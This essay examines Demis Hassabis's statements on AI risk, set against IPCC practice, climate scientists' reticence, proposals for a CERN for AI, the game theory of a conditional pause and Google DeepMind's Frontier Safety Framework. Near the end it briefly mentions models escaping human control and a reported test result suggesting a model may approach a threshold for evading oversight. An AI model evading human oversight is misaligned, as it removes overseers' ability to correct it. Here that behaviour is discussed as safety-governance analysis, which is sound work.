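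Hassabis does some of this. The unknowns he listed for Fridman, such as how controllable AI systems will be, are in effect a short list of governing factors, but he rarely says what result would make him more or less worried. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", and "non-zero" is a clear example. By the IPCC's standards, then, Hassabis may well be justified in withholding a probability, but he should say much more than "non-zero" in its place.

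The IPCC's rules also allow authors to give numbers in some cases where there is no track record. Authors can base a likelihood on expert judgement, including formal surveys of experts, if they have high confidence in the result. They can also assess a cause and its effect separately. In the case of AI, they might have little idea whether anyone will build a dangerous system but be fairly sure what would happen if someone did. The guidance recommends this particularly for conditional outcomes with severe consequences. It also encourages authors to describe unlikely extremes, in numbers if possible, because these can matter more than likelier but milder outcomes.

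People in a group tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so in their guidance Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion begins. Google DeepMind could do this with its safety researchers and publish the spread of answers. Reporters would still quote the highest figure, but they couldn't attach it to Hassabis, and readers would learn whether the people closest to the models mostly agree. A published spread ought to appeal to him if his main objection is false precision, but it won't if he is mainly worried about the headline.

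### How far the comparison holds

Climate scientists can check their work against measurements, which AI researchers mostly can't do. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. It actually rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, so everyone could see how far off the projection was. Ice cores also preserve a record of the atmosphere covering several hundred thousand years. Nobody has a comparable record of how much control people have over their machines, or even an agreed unit for measuring it.

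Climate scientists also broadly agree on how greenhouse gases trap heat, though they argue about how much warming to expect. In AI, Hassabis and Yann LeCun disagree about whether general intelligence exists, and no established theory settles the matter. An AI panel might therefore spend much of its first report explaining why its members disagree. This could still be useful, because governments now hear from whichever expert happens to be testifying.

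Speed is a more serious obstacle. The IPCC publishes its comprehensive assessments every five to seven years. Its current cycle began in July 2023, three months before Hassabis spoke to the Guardian. Experts were due to review the first draft of the new report on the physical science of climate change between 10 August and 2 October 2026, with further stages to follow. If governments had founded an AI panel on the day of the Guardian interview and given it the same timetable, its first full report would come out between October 2028 and October 2030. In May 2026 Hassabis thought that AGI could arrive within four years, so the panel's first assessment of AGI might well appear after AGI did. He said he wanted to avoid the delay of the climate response, but copying the IPCC too closely would repeat some of that delay.

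The most important difference is who has the evidence. Any competent laboratory can measure the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but a company that trains a frontier model owns it, decides which outsiders can examine it, and may never publish the results of its own tests. The IPCC lets its authors use industry reports but makes them responsible for checking the quality of those reports. Outside scientists can hardly check a company's account of a model that only the company can run. A panel that assessed only published research would depend on what the companies chose to publish, and Hassabis was running one of those companies when he proposed it.

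The panel Hassabis proposed would also have placed little burden on Google, because a panel that reviews the literature can't delay a product. His proposal is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. In the same interview, however, he mentioned an atomic energy agency for AI, whose inspectors could burden Google a great deal.

### When careful scientists understate a danger

One part of climate science looks quite like the problem of AI catastrophe. The West Antarctic ice sheet could break up and raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries to millennia. When the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, new observations showed parts of the ice changing much faster than models had predicted. The IPCC therefore had reason to think a possible disaster was getting closer, but no reliable way to calculate the risk.

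They calculated what they could calculate well, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would stay roughly constant. This produced a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, and they stated that the range left out any rapid change in ice flow. They could instead have used the old models with a warning attached, published several rough estimates, or presented their figure as a probable minimum.

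James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, thought this was dangerously misleading. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he pointed out that the press was reporting "reduced" predictions, as if the scientists had become less worried. The IPCC had given exact figures for the part of the problem it could estimate but none for the most important part, and the public assumed the figures covered the whole problem.

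He gave an example of how much the omission might matter. Suppose the ice sheets add 1 centimetre to the sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that their contribution doubles every decade. They would add 2 centimetres in the next decade, 4 in the one after that, and 256 in the decade ending in 2095. The nine decades together come to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres,

or a little over 5 metres. At a steady 1 centimetre a decade, the total would be 9 centimetres. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption about doubling, which Hansen admitted he couldn't prove. He was confident only that it was far better than assuming a straight line.

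Hansen called the underlying habit scientific reticence. He believed that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about failing to warn of a real danger, because a false alarm embarrasses them sooner. Caution also brought professional rewards. After a 1978 paper by the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, Hansen noticed that colleagues who called the paper alarmist came across as more authoritative. Hansen lost promised research funding from the US Department of Energy after a 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels. Later, in a court case, a lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists in private.

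In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues used several published reviews to compare earlier projections with what had happened since, and interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and on the Antarctic ice. They found that projections had more often been too low than too high, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Sea level, summer melting of Arctic sea ice and the heat absorbed by the upper ocean had all exceeded projections.

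Their example from ozone research shows why a careful person might learn to keep quiet. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Arctic ozone later fell to a record low in the winter of 2010–11. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many future climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports.

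Brysse and colleagues thought outside pressure was only part of the explanation. Scientists value restraint and distrust claims that provoke emotion, so they tend to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Critics who accuse them of alarmism then make them even more cautious. Some scientists respond by giving no estimate, which Brysse and colleagues suggested might be "the ultimate version of under-prediction".

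The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Hansen conceded that he couldn't see how to prove that reticence existed. Brysse and colleagues relied on a small number of cases, and the IPCC's record on temperature doesn't fit their thesis especially well. Its first report predicted more warming than occurred, and later projections were roughly on target. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 sea level chapter said they had made the best judgement they could with the information available, and Brysse and colleagues accepted that this might be true. BioEd Online reported that other scientists were uncomfortable with what they saw as Hansen's impatience with caution. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard who reviewed a later article for Science Feedback, rejected the claim that climate scientists had completely underestimated the problem and said their projections had been broadly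 consistent since at least the 1980s.

Even a modest version of the thesis complicates the question of Hassabis's motives. If he is restrained purely because he is a conscientious scientist, he may still be understating the danger. A scientist's concern for evidence is also not always separate from his concern for reputation, because scientists earn their colleagues' respect partly by sounding restrained. In climate science, the pressure from industry came from outside the field. When Hassabis made his comparison, he had a scientist's habits and also ran the business that had something to lose, so the professional and commercial pressures would have been very hard to tell apart, perhaps even for him.

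Scientific reticence might explain why Hassabis says so little about the size of the danger, but it can't fully explain how he talks about AI. Someone with a general distaste for drama should be wary of dramatic good news too, yet he expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution tenfold. Being specific about the benefits but not the harm also carries the risk that Hansen identified in the 2007 report. An audience that hears figures for the benefits and only "non-zero" for the harm may conclude that the harm is small.

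### The panels that now exist

Two international bodies now do part of what Hassabis asked for in 2023. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. In it, a large group of independent experts reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers but don't negotiate the text line by line, so the experts can publish every year and use plainer language than diplomats might allow. But this also means that no government has bound itself to the findings, whereas the main benefit of the IPCC's slow approval process is that governments do.

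The other body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will serve until February 2029 and report annually.

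The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. That is extremely fast by the IPCC's standards, but it can't have left much time for similar rounds of review. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel found that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said "We can no longer say we did not know" and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026).

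The panel itself was less sure that governments know enough. According to a summary of the report in beSpacific's *UN*, governments need good evidence to regulate AI well, but may lose their chance to act if they wait for it to become conclusive. Hansen saw much the same difficulty in the ice sheets. This is a problem for anyone who wants talk about AI to stay within the evidence. It doesn't justify exaggeration, but it means scientists have to report worrying signs while they are still ambiguous, and accept that some will be false alarms, like the Arctic ozone hole predicted in 1992.

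Neither body can make a company hand over a model or its test results. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the UN panel's mandate as "strictly scientific" and "non-political". That probably helps the panel gain trust, but it leaves it dependent on what companies disclose. A determined government could require disclosure from companies in its territory, and the United States, home to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, is best placed to do so. But the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with China, Russia and America's European allies in favour, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported.

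## The proposal for a CERN for AI and the offer to pause if everyone does

In Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he had always dreamed of researchers collaborating as AGI came close. He sometimes talked about an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where "all the best minds in the world" would work on the final steps together.

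Hassabis proposed combining a joint laboratory with a pause, and the plan depends on both. If companies kept building AI while the laboratory worked slowly and carefully, one of them would probably get to AGI first.

### What Hassabis wants to copy from CERN

After the Second World War, leading scientists, including the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, lobbied European governments for a shared laboratory, and CERN opened in 1954. Its member states share the cost of equipment that none of them could afford alone. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Each member state has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. In an essay on the idea of a CERN for AI, Chatham House suggested that this arrangement helps protect the laboratory from special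 interests and domination by any one country.

Hassabis seems to care more about how CERN's scientists work than about its equipment. In Davos he said he wanted the last steps to AGI done rigorously and with all of society involved, including philosophers, social scientists and economists as well as technologists. Together they would work out what people want from AGI and how to use it for everyone's benefit. It makes sense to include people from outside technology, because engineers may be able to test whether a system does what they intend, but they can't settle what they should intend by testing.

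The comparison with CERN is weaker on funding. Physicists needed governments to pay for a collider because no company would profit from one, whereas AI companies already own huge data centres and sell what they build there. CERN also never had to persuade anyone to stop doing physics elsewhere, but a joint AI laboratory would slow the race only if its competitors joined it or stopped.

### How the idea changed between 2022 and 2026

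Hassabis described an early version of the idea in March 2022, before ChatGPT. On *DeepMind: The Podcast*, Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he said. In the "gray zone" before AGI, he said, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's greatest minds to help, a team he called "Avengers assembled", and had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that this work was more pressing than the best problems in mathematics.

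Hassabis didn't say then that everyone else would have to pause too. Perhaps he took that for granted or thought DeepMind was far enough ahead to pause alone. One reader of the published excerpts asked which he meant, and why the mathematicians should wait for the gray zone if the problem was so pressing. The second question is a good one, because a proof that takes ten years would come too late if people started on it two years before AGI.

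In an October 2023 Guardian interview, quoted by OODA Loop, Hassabis said he would eventually like "a Cern for AI safety", which would do international safety research. By January 2026, when he spoke in Davos, he wanted a CERN that would take the final steps in building AGI. Google would have to give up the chance to build AGI itself to support that plan, whereas supporting a safety laboratory would mean lending some researchers and giving outsiders access to its models.

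Hassabis grew less hopeful about international cooperation as his proposal expanded. In 2025 he told Perrigo that he lay awake at night worrying about whether countries, companies and researchers would cooperate in the final steps towards AGI. That June, four months after his gloomy remarks in Paris, he still thought such cooperation looked difficult, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025).

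During the same week in Davos, he appeared with Dario Amodei of Anthropic in a session moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. He added that safety would be much harder if separate projects raced each other, which they were already doing. As in his July essay, he said that safety depended on having enough time. In January he said only that "it may be we don't have that", but by July he was sure we didn't. He deserves some credit for saying, while running one of the competitors, that AGI isn't being built in the way he had hoped.

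### What Google DeepMind's own researchers proposed

Eleven researchers, three of them at Google DeepMind, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) three months before the Guardian interview. The paper compared four models for institutions that governments might create for AI.

| Proposed body | Existing examples | What it would do | Main difficulties |
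| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build expert agreement about benefits and risks | Little research to assess; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | Slow rule-making; persuading countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Develop or acquire advanced AI and share access to it | Spreading dangerous technology |
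| AI Safety Project | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Research how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse | Getting access to models; taking safety researchers away from companies |

Hassabis's 2023 plan closely follows three of these, in the order IPCC, CERN, IAEA. The CERN-like body here is a safety laboratory with its own computing power that would study the companies' models by agreement with them. The project he described in Davos is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative with a safety laboratory inside it. Ho and colleagues thought the two could be combined. But their reasons for developing AI jointly were to share its benefits and to ease competition between states, which they called the more speculative reason. They didn't propose that competing companies hand over the last stage of AGI development so that it could be done slowly.

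Ho and colleagues also had doubts about the safety laboratory. Safety researchers may do their best work next to the people building the models, so moving them elsewhere could make the companies less safe. Outsiders with deep access to a model might also copy it. They suggested joint appointments for the first problem and tight limits on who sees what for the second. Researchers can design many safety tests with the same kind of access customers have, and those who study a model's inner workings may not need the newest model.

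Chatham House also argued that a public laboratory doing only safety research would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, so it would learn about them late and might struggle to attract good scientists. Hassabis's more ambitious version avoids this by putting those systems inside the joint laboratory, but it would require far more from the companies.

### Would a joint laboratory be safer?

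A single organisation with the best researchers and most of the chips may reach AGI sooner. Hassabis could reply that people rush because they have rivals, and that a single laboratory would have none. This is true if nearly everyone joins. If the American companies merged their efforts and China stayed out, the result might be a faster laboratory whose staff still felt they were in a race. Chatham House lists delays and cost overruns among the usual drawbacks of big scientific collaborations, though someone who wants the final steps taken slowly might welcome the delays.

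A single laboratory would also have no equally capable competitor to show that another method worked better if its safety plan were wrong. And whoever controlled the laboratory would control the most powerful technology in the world. CERN's rule of one vote per country would help spread that control, but the United States, whose companies would contribute most of the technology, seems unlikely to let smaller countries outvote it.

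Minton Beddoes made the most common objection when she said in Davos that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". Hassabis wants the laboratory because companies and countries are competing instead of cooperating, but they can't create it until they cooperate. If they could agree to merge their most valuable projects, they could presumably also agree on safety rules, which would demand less of them.

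A joint project might still attract countries that would refuse rules alone, because it offers them a share of the technology, while rules offer only restrictions. Ho and colleagues similarly suggested that access to safe AI could be a reward for accepting regulation. CERN's history is also encouraging, since European countries founded it less than a decade after fighting one another. But Chatham House thought that starting an international body was arguably harder today, with most of the leading laboratories in the United States and China. CERN's founding members also weren't giving up a decisive lead over their rivals.

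### What a worked-out proposal looks like

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, blamed much of the scepticism about a CERN for AI on the lack of a detailed plan. He had worked at OpenAI when he helped write the Ho paper. He proposed a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would do four things, roughly in this order:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
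2. Speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for going well beyond human intelligence safely.
3. Carry out that plan.
4. Distribute the benefits around the world.

The order is his answer to the worry that pooling knowledge would speed everything up. He thought that if members shared their best methods for making AI more capable before they had good security, somebody would probably steal the results. So he would start with the highest level of security on a scale from the research organisation RAND. He wanted the world to be confident that nobody could remove a model from the data centre without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

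Under his plan, governments would push chipmakers to add security features, because individual AI companies have little bargaining power with Nvidia. The US National Security Agency might regularly test security by trying to break in. Managers might divide up the technical secrets so that no single leaker could give away the whole project, and whistleblowers would have strong protections.

Brundage wasn't sure this was the right plan, and much of it is open to dispute. For example, he wanted one project to be far enough ahead to take its time over safety, but it may never get that lead if capable companies stay outside. Critics can raise such objections only because he wrote the plan down. Hassabis named no members, budget, voting rule or starting date in his answer to Chang. Nobody could expect a full plan in a live interview, but he had been talking about the idea for almost four years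 and ran a laboratory that employed experts on the subject.

The vagueness matters because other people use the same name for something else. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes an institution that aims partly for trustworthy AI and partly for European competitiveness. Its founding members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, and it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. CFG wanted it to be able to advance the world's most powerful systems one day. Unless the existing companies paused, it would then add another competitor to the race that Hassabis wants to slow down.

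### Why inspectors may matter more

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check what countries are doing in their own nuclear facilities, rather than running a joint laboratory. In 2023 Hassabis said that, after the CERN-like body, "maybe" AI would need some equivalent of the IAEA "one day". But a worldwide pause would need inspectors from the beginning, because no company would stop for long without knowing that its rivals had stopped too.

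Ho and colleagues described several degrees of checking. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could review whether each country enforces the agreed standards, as happens in aviation. Inspectors could also look for large data centres and visit them, the option closest to what the IAEA does. It is harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive checks. Negotiators struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and failed to agree on it for biological ones.

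A big AI project is difficult to hide from inspectors because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which come from a small number of companies in a few countries. Software might even monitor a training run without revealing a company's secrets. But a finished model, unlike enriched uranium, is a file that anybody with access can copy, so inspectors need to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes.

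They also have a limited time in which this will be practical. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model costs C to train today, the cost of an equally capable one after t years would be

C × 10^(−t/2).

A training run that costs $100 million now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Inspectors would have to watch only a handful of companies today but eventually thousands of organisations, which is a strong reason not to leave inspections until last.

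Hassabis has a reasonable argument for his order. Governments probably won't admit inspectors until scientists persuade them of the danger, and inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous models until someone works out how to recognise one. But a pause is simpler to enforce, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. They could do that while scientists were still arguing about the risks.

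### What an offer to pause can tell us

Supporters of AI safety applauded Hassabis's answer to Chang. But the writer Robert Wright, in a newsletter reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis had added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

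A simple game shows why a sincere person might attach that condition and why we still learn little from the offer. Suppose your laboratory and a rival must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for your laboratory, and the second is how good it is for your rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
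| **You pause** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A laboratory does better by pausing (4) than by racing (3) if its rival pauses, but better by racing (2) than by pausing alone (0) if its rival races. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but they can easily end up racing because neither trusts the other.

How much trust do you need? Let q be the probability that your rival pauses. Pausing gives you 4q on average, while racing gives you 3q + 2(1 − q), so you should pause only if

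4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3.

A pause is harder to justify when more laboratories are involved. If five rivals decide independently and any one of them can ruin the pause by racing, the chance that all five pause must exceed two-thirds, so each must be about 92 percent likely to pause. Hassabis could therefore sincerely want a pause and still be right not to start one alone.

Suppose you can announce, before anyone decides, that you are willing to pause. Whether you plan to pause or race, you want your rival to pause, because you get 4 instead of 0 if you pause and 3 instead of 2 if you race. You would make the same announcement in both cases, so your rival can't use it to tell which you plan to do.

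Economists call this cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice and don't bind the speaker. Robert Aumann made essentially this argument about a game with the same structure in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin agreed in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that the argument had force, but suspected that talking would still help people cooperate. They had a point, because if your announcement persuades your rival to pause, your best move is to pause too. So a public offer might help bring about a pause even though it proves nothing about the person making it.

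Keeping an agreement to pause is a company's best move only if it values a joint pause more than racing alone. A company that valued being first to AGI more would break the agreement, and it would be even keener for its rivals to pause. Outsiders can't see how an executive values these outcomes. We would expect Hassabis's answer, that he would pause if everyone did, from someone who badly wants a pause, but also from someone who wants the credit for offering one. The answer carried some risk, since shareholders may dislike it and critics can quote it back at him, but that risk is small compared with what the company would lose by actually stopping.

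### Does the whole world have to agree?

Some of Hassabis's other remarks suggest that his condition was too strict. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he told Chang in the same interview that Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind" and hadn't yet shown that they could innovate beyond the frontier. If that was right, the Western companies could have paused together for three months and still been ahead. Their Chinese competitors might also have slowed down, with fewer new Western advances to learn from. Such a pause might be too short to solve anything fundamental, but "no use" seems too strong.

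In the game, a player with a lead loses less by pausing alone. If the lone pauser gets 1 instead of 0, pausing is the better choice whenever the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause, down from 67 percent.

Amodei would use this by lengthening the lead. When he said in Davos that he wished the world had more time, Minton Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down." He replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. An enforceable agreement with them, he said, would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. Stopping the sales might produce a pause without a treaty, but it would antagonise a country whose scientists Hassabis presumably wants in his laboratory.

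When cooperation between governments looks unlikely, Hassabis turns to cooperation between the heads of the laboratories. Stellar Moments quoted him saying he was on "pretty good terms" with nearly all of them and noted that he worked closely with Anthropic on safety and security. Those relationships could make a Western pause easier to arrange, but by his own argument a Western pause alone would be no use.

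### More informative things Google could do

Google could turn the offer into a contract. Alphabet's board could sign an agreement to stop training models above a certain size for six months, to take effect only when a list of named competitors had signed it too. Google wouldn't have to go first and would lose nothing if the others refused, but it would be bound if they all signed. A company that hoped to race while the others paused would have a reason not to sign. Some self-interested companies might sign because they preferred a joint pause to a race, but their motives would matter much less once the contract bound them. Competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to hold back their products, so governments would probably have to approve the arrangement. Hassabis took a step in this direction in July 2026 by proposing a US standards body that could coordinate a slowdown between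 laboratories, Semafor reported.

Letting outside inspectors test their methods in Google's data centres would be stronger evidence that the offer is sincere. Google would have to spend money and give up some secrecy even if no competitor followed, and the tests would help solve the verification problem that makes a pause so difficult. A company that only wanted credit for the offer would have little reason to make a pause possible.

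Google could also start a small version of the safety laboratory without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House noted that leading companies, including Google DeepMind, had already promised some researchers access to their models, but doubted how much those promises would mean without legal requirements. Google could give an independent international group full access to an older model, which would carry less commercial risk than sharing the newest one, and let the group publish its findings.

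Hassabis could say what would make him call for the pause. In 2022 he listed signs he would look for on the way to AGI, such as a system producing a new scientific theory that held up, or coming up with its own problem to solve. In Davos he said that asking the right question or forming a new hypothesis was still much harder for AI than solving existing problems. If those are the signs that the gray zone has begun, he could commit to calling for a pause when a specific test shows them. Without such a commitment, he can keep saying that the time to pause is close, and his competitors can keep agreeing, until AGI arrives.

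## The appeal to the scientific method and DeepMind's own publishing record

Hassabis thinks people should deal with AI's dangers by studying them scientifically. He made the argument most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He said researchers should use the scientific method to understand what AI can do, where it fails and what risks it carries, then use that knowledge to design guardrails, and monitor and study those guardrails too.

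Hassabis contrasted the scientific method with a "hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later". He said the hacker approach has its place and is amazing for progress, but something as consequential as AI calls for as much foresight as possible. He also said scientists should be careful about the claims they make for their systems, so he seems to regard measured talk as part of doing science properly.

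Few people would argue for handling AI unscientifically. It is harder to say whether science can produce the answers before anyone builds AGI, and whether Google DeepMind works the way he recommends.

### Whether there is time to do the science

AlphaFold is the best example in favour of his approach, but DeepMind trained it on about 150,000 protein shapes that structural biologists had spent thirty to forty years measuring with expensive equipment. Hassabis told Manyika that this was "just about enough data". He said that before applying AI to a problem, he checks that it has an enormous number of possible answers, data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

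Controlling AGI doesn't look like that, since it has no past cases and no agreed measure. Hassabis uses these criteria to pick problems for AI, so it would be unfair to treat them as his definition of science. Still, judged by them, his success in biology seems to be weak evidence that safety researchers will succeed in time. Those researchers do have plenty of smaller failures to study in today's models.

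Today's models may also differ from AGI in important ways. At the San Francisco summit in December 2025, Hassabis guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as big as AlphaGo or the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, Axios reported. If he is right, AGI will depend on inventions that don't exist yet and so can't be tested for safety. But he also told Manyika he had no doubt that today's kind of model would form the backbone of AGI, so work on current systems should still be useful, though it's unclear how much of it will carry over.

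The most obvious objection comes from Hassabis's own timetable. In January 2026 he said "we don't have a lot of time" to sort things out before AGI (Albergotti, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). According to McDowell, he told an audience at Stanford in June that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. By the estimate Hassabis gave in May 2026, safety researchers may have four years or less, while the biologists who gathered AlphaFold's data had at least thirty years.

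The comparison is a little unfair, because experiments on AI are much quicker than experiments on proteins. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, and future models may do some of the research. But quick experiments only help with research questions that can be studied by testing existing models.

Someone who trusts the scientific method and thinks there is too little time to apply it ought to want slower development, and Hassabis apparently does. He told Albergotti "it may be a good thing" that AI isn't advancing as fast as it might. But he was talking about shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research, neither of which is a safety policy.

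The scientific method also has a commercial use. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of the December interview, Hassabis presented the method as DeepMind's edge because it let the laboratory change course when bigger models started to show results. A company could therefore be sincerely devoted to the scientific method and still use it mainly to reach AGI sooner.

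### A test with a definite answer

A scientific approach to AI risk would require researchers to state their predictions in advance, run tests that could prove them wrong, publish even embarrassing results, and let outsiders repeat the tests. Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI that starts well by this standard. He suggested giving an AI system no knowledge from after 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he told Manyika.

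It might be difficult to keep later physics out of the training data. Apart from that, everyone would know what counted as success, and Hassabis would be clearly wrong if a current model passed.

An equally clear test for danger would be very useful. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules that three of the company's senior staff described as "a scientific and evidence-based approach" to AI risks (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

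### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The company first published the rules in May 2024 and has revised them three times since. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. It covers the misuse of models for cyberattacks, for manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers the danger that models speed up AI research too much or escape human control. The process works roughly like this:

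1. Staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum capabilities it would need. They call this a critical capability level.
2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, they run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each level. They give the model tools and extra computing power, because a determined user might do the same.
3. They set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model is less likely to cross the critical level between one assessment and the next.
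4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, they examine the danger more closely and draw up a response plan. This usually means safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model.
5. If a model reaches the critical level, they write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept it before general release.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

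For example, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. For such models, Google DeepMind recommends security that can withstand insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It accepts that states might also want to steal the models, but thinks stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders could use AI too.

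We can write the additional expected harm as a simple formula. Suppose n groups attempt a major attack each year, a successful attack does damage H, and the model raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁. If the number of attempts stays the same, the additional expected harm per year is

n × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

With 100 attempts, damage of $1 billion from each success, and a rise in the success rate from 1 to 3 percent, this comes to 100 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or $2 billion. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much damage counts as severe, so two people could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about whether the model had reached the critical level. The prediction that a model is below that level is therefore much less definite than the prediction that it won't discover general relativity.

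The company admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. That is reasonable, and a precise threshold based on poor estimates might be worse than an honest judgement. But the company could still publish the estimates behind its judgements so that outsiders could see where they disagreed.

### The trouble with comparing yourself to your rivals

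Google DeepMind may consider what other companies' public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable. If a competitor's model has already raised the attackers' chance of success to 2.5 percent, releasing Google's model adds only half a percentage point, or $500 million of expected harm instead of $2 billion.

As a claim about cause and effect, this is reasonable, because attackers could use the other model. But every company can reason the same way. Suppose four companies release models one after another, and each release raises the chance of a successful attack by half a percentage point. Each company could honestly report that its own release made little difference, since it added only $500 million of expected harm, but together the four releases would have raised the chance from 1 to 3 percent and added the full $2 billion.

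Google DeepMind acknowledges this weakness, writing that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar ones. Hassabis makes the same argument about pausing. In both cases, the drawback is that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone.

### Whether a bad result changes anything

Google designs tests that produce results it would presumably prefer not to have, which a company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to do. ConductAtlas noted in a commentary on the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had. The results for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, were more serious. In a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the safety documents, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that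 Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the tracked level for evading human oversight.

It is less clear how much a bad result can stop. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge it still far from the critical level, their response may include moving the threshold. This is sensible if they set it too low. But scientists often register their plans before an experiment so that they can't change the pass mark after seeing the results. Google could address this concern by publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

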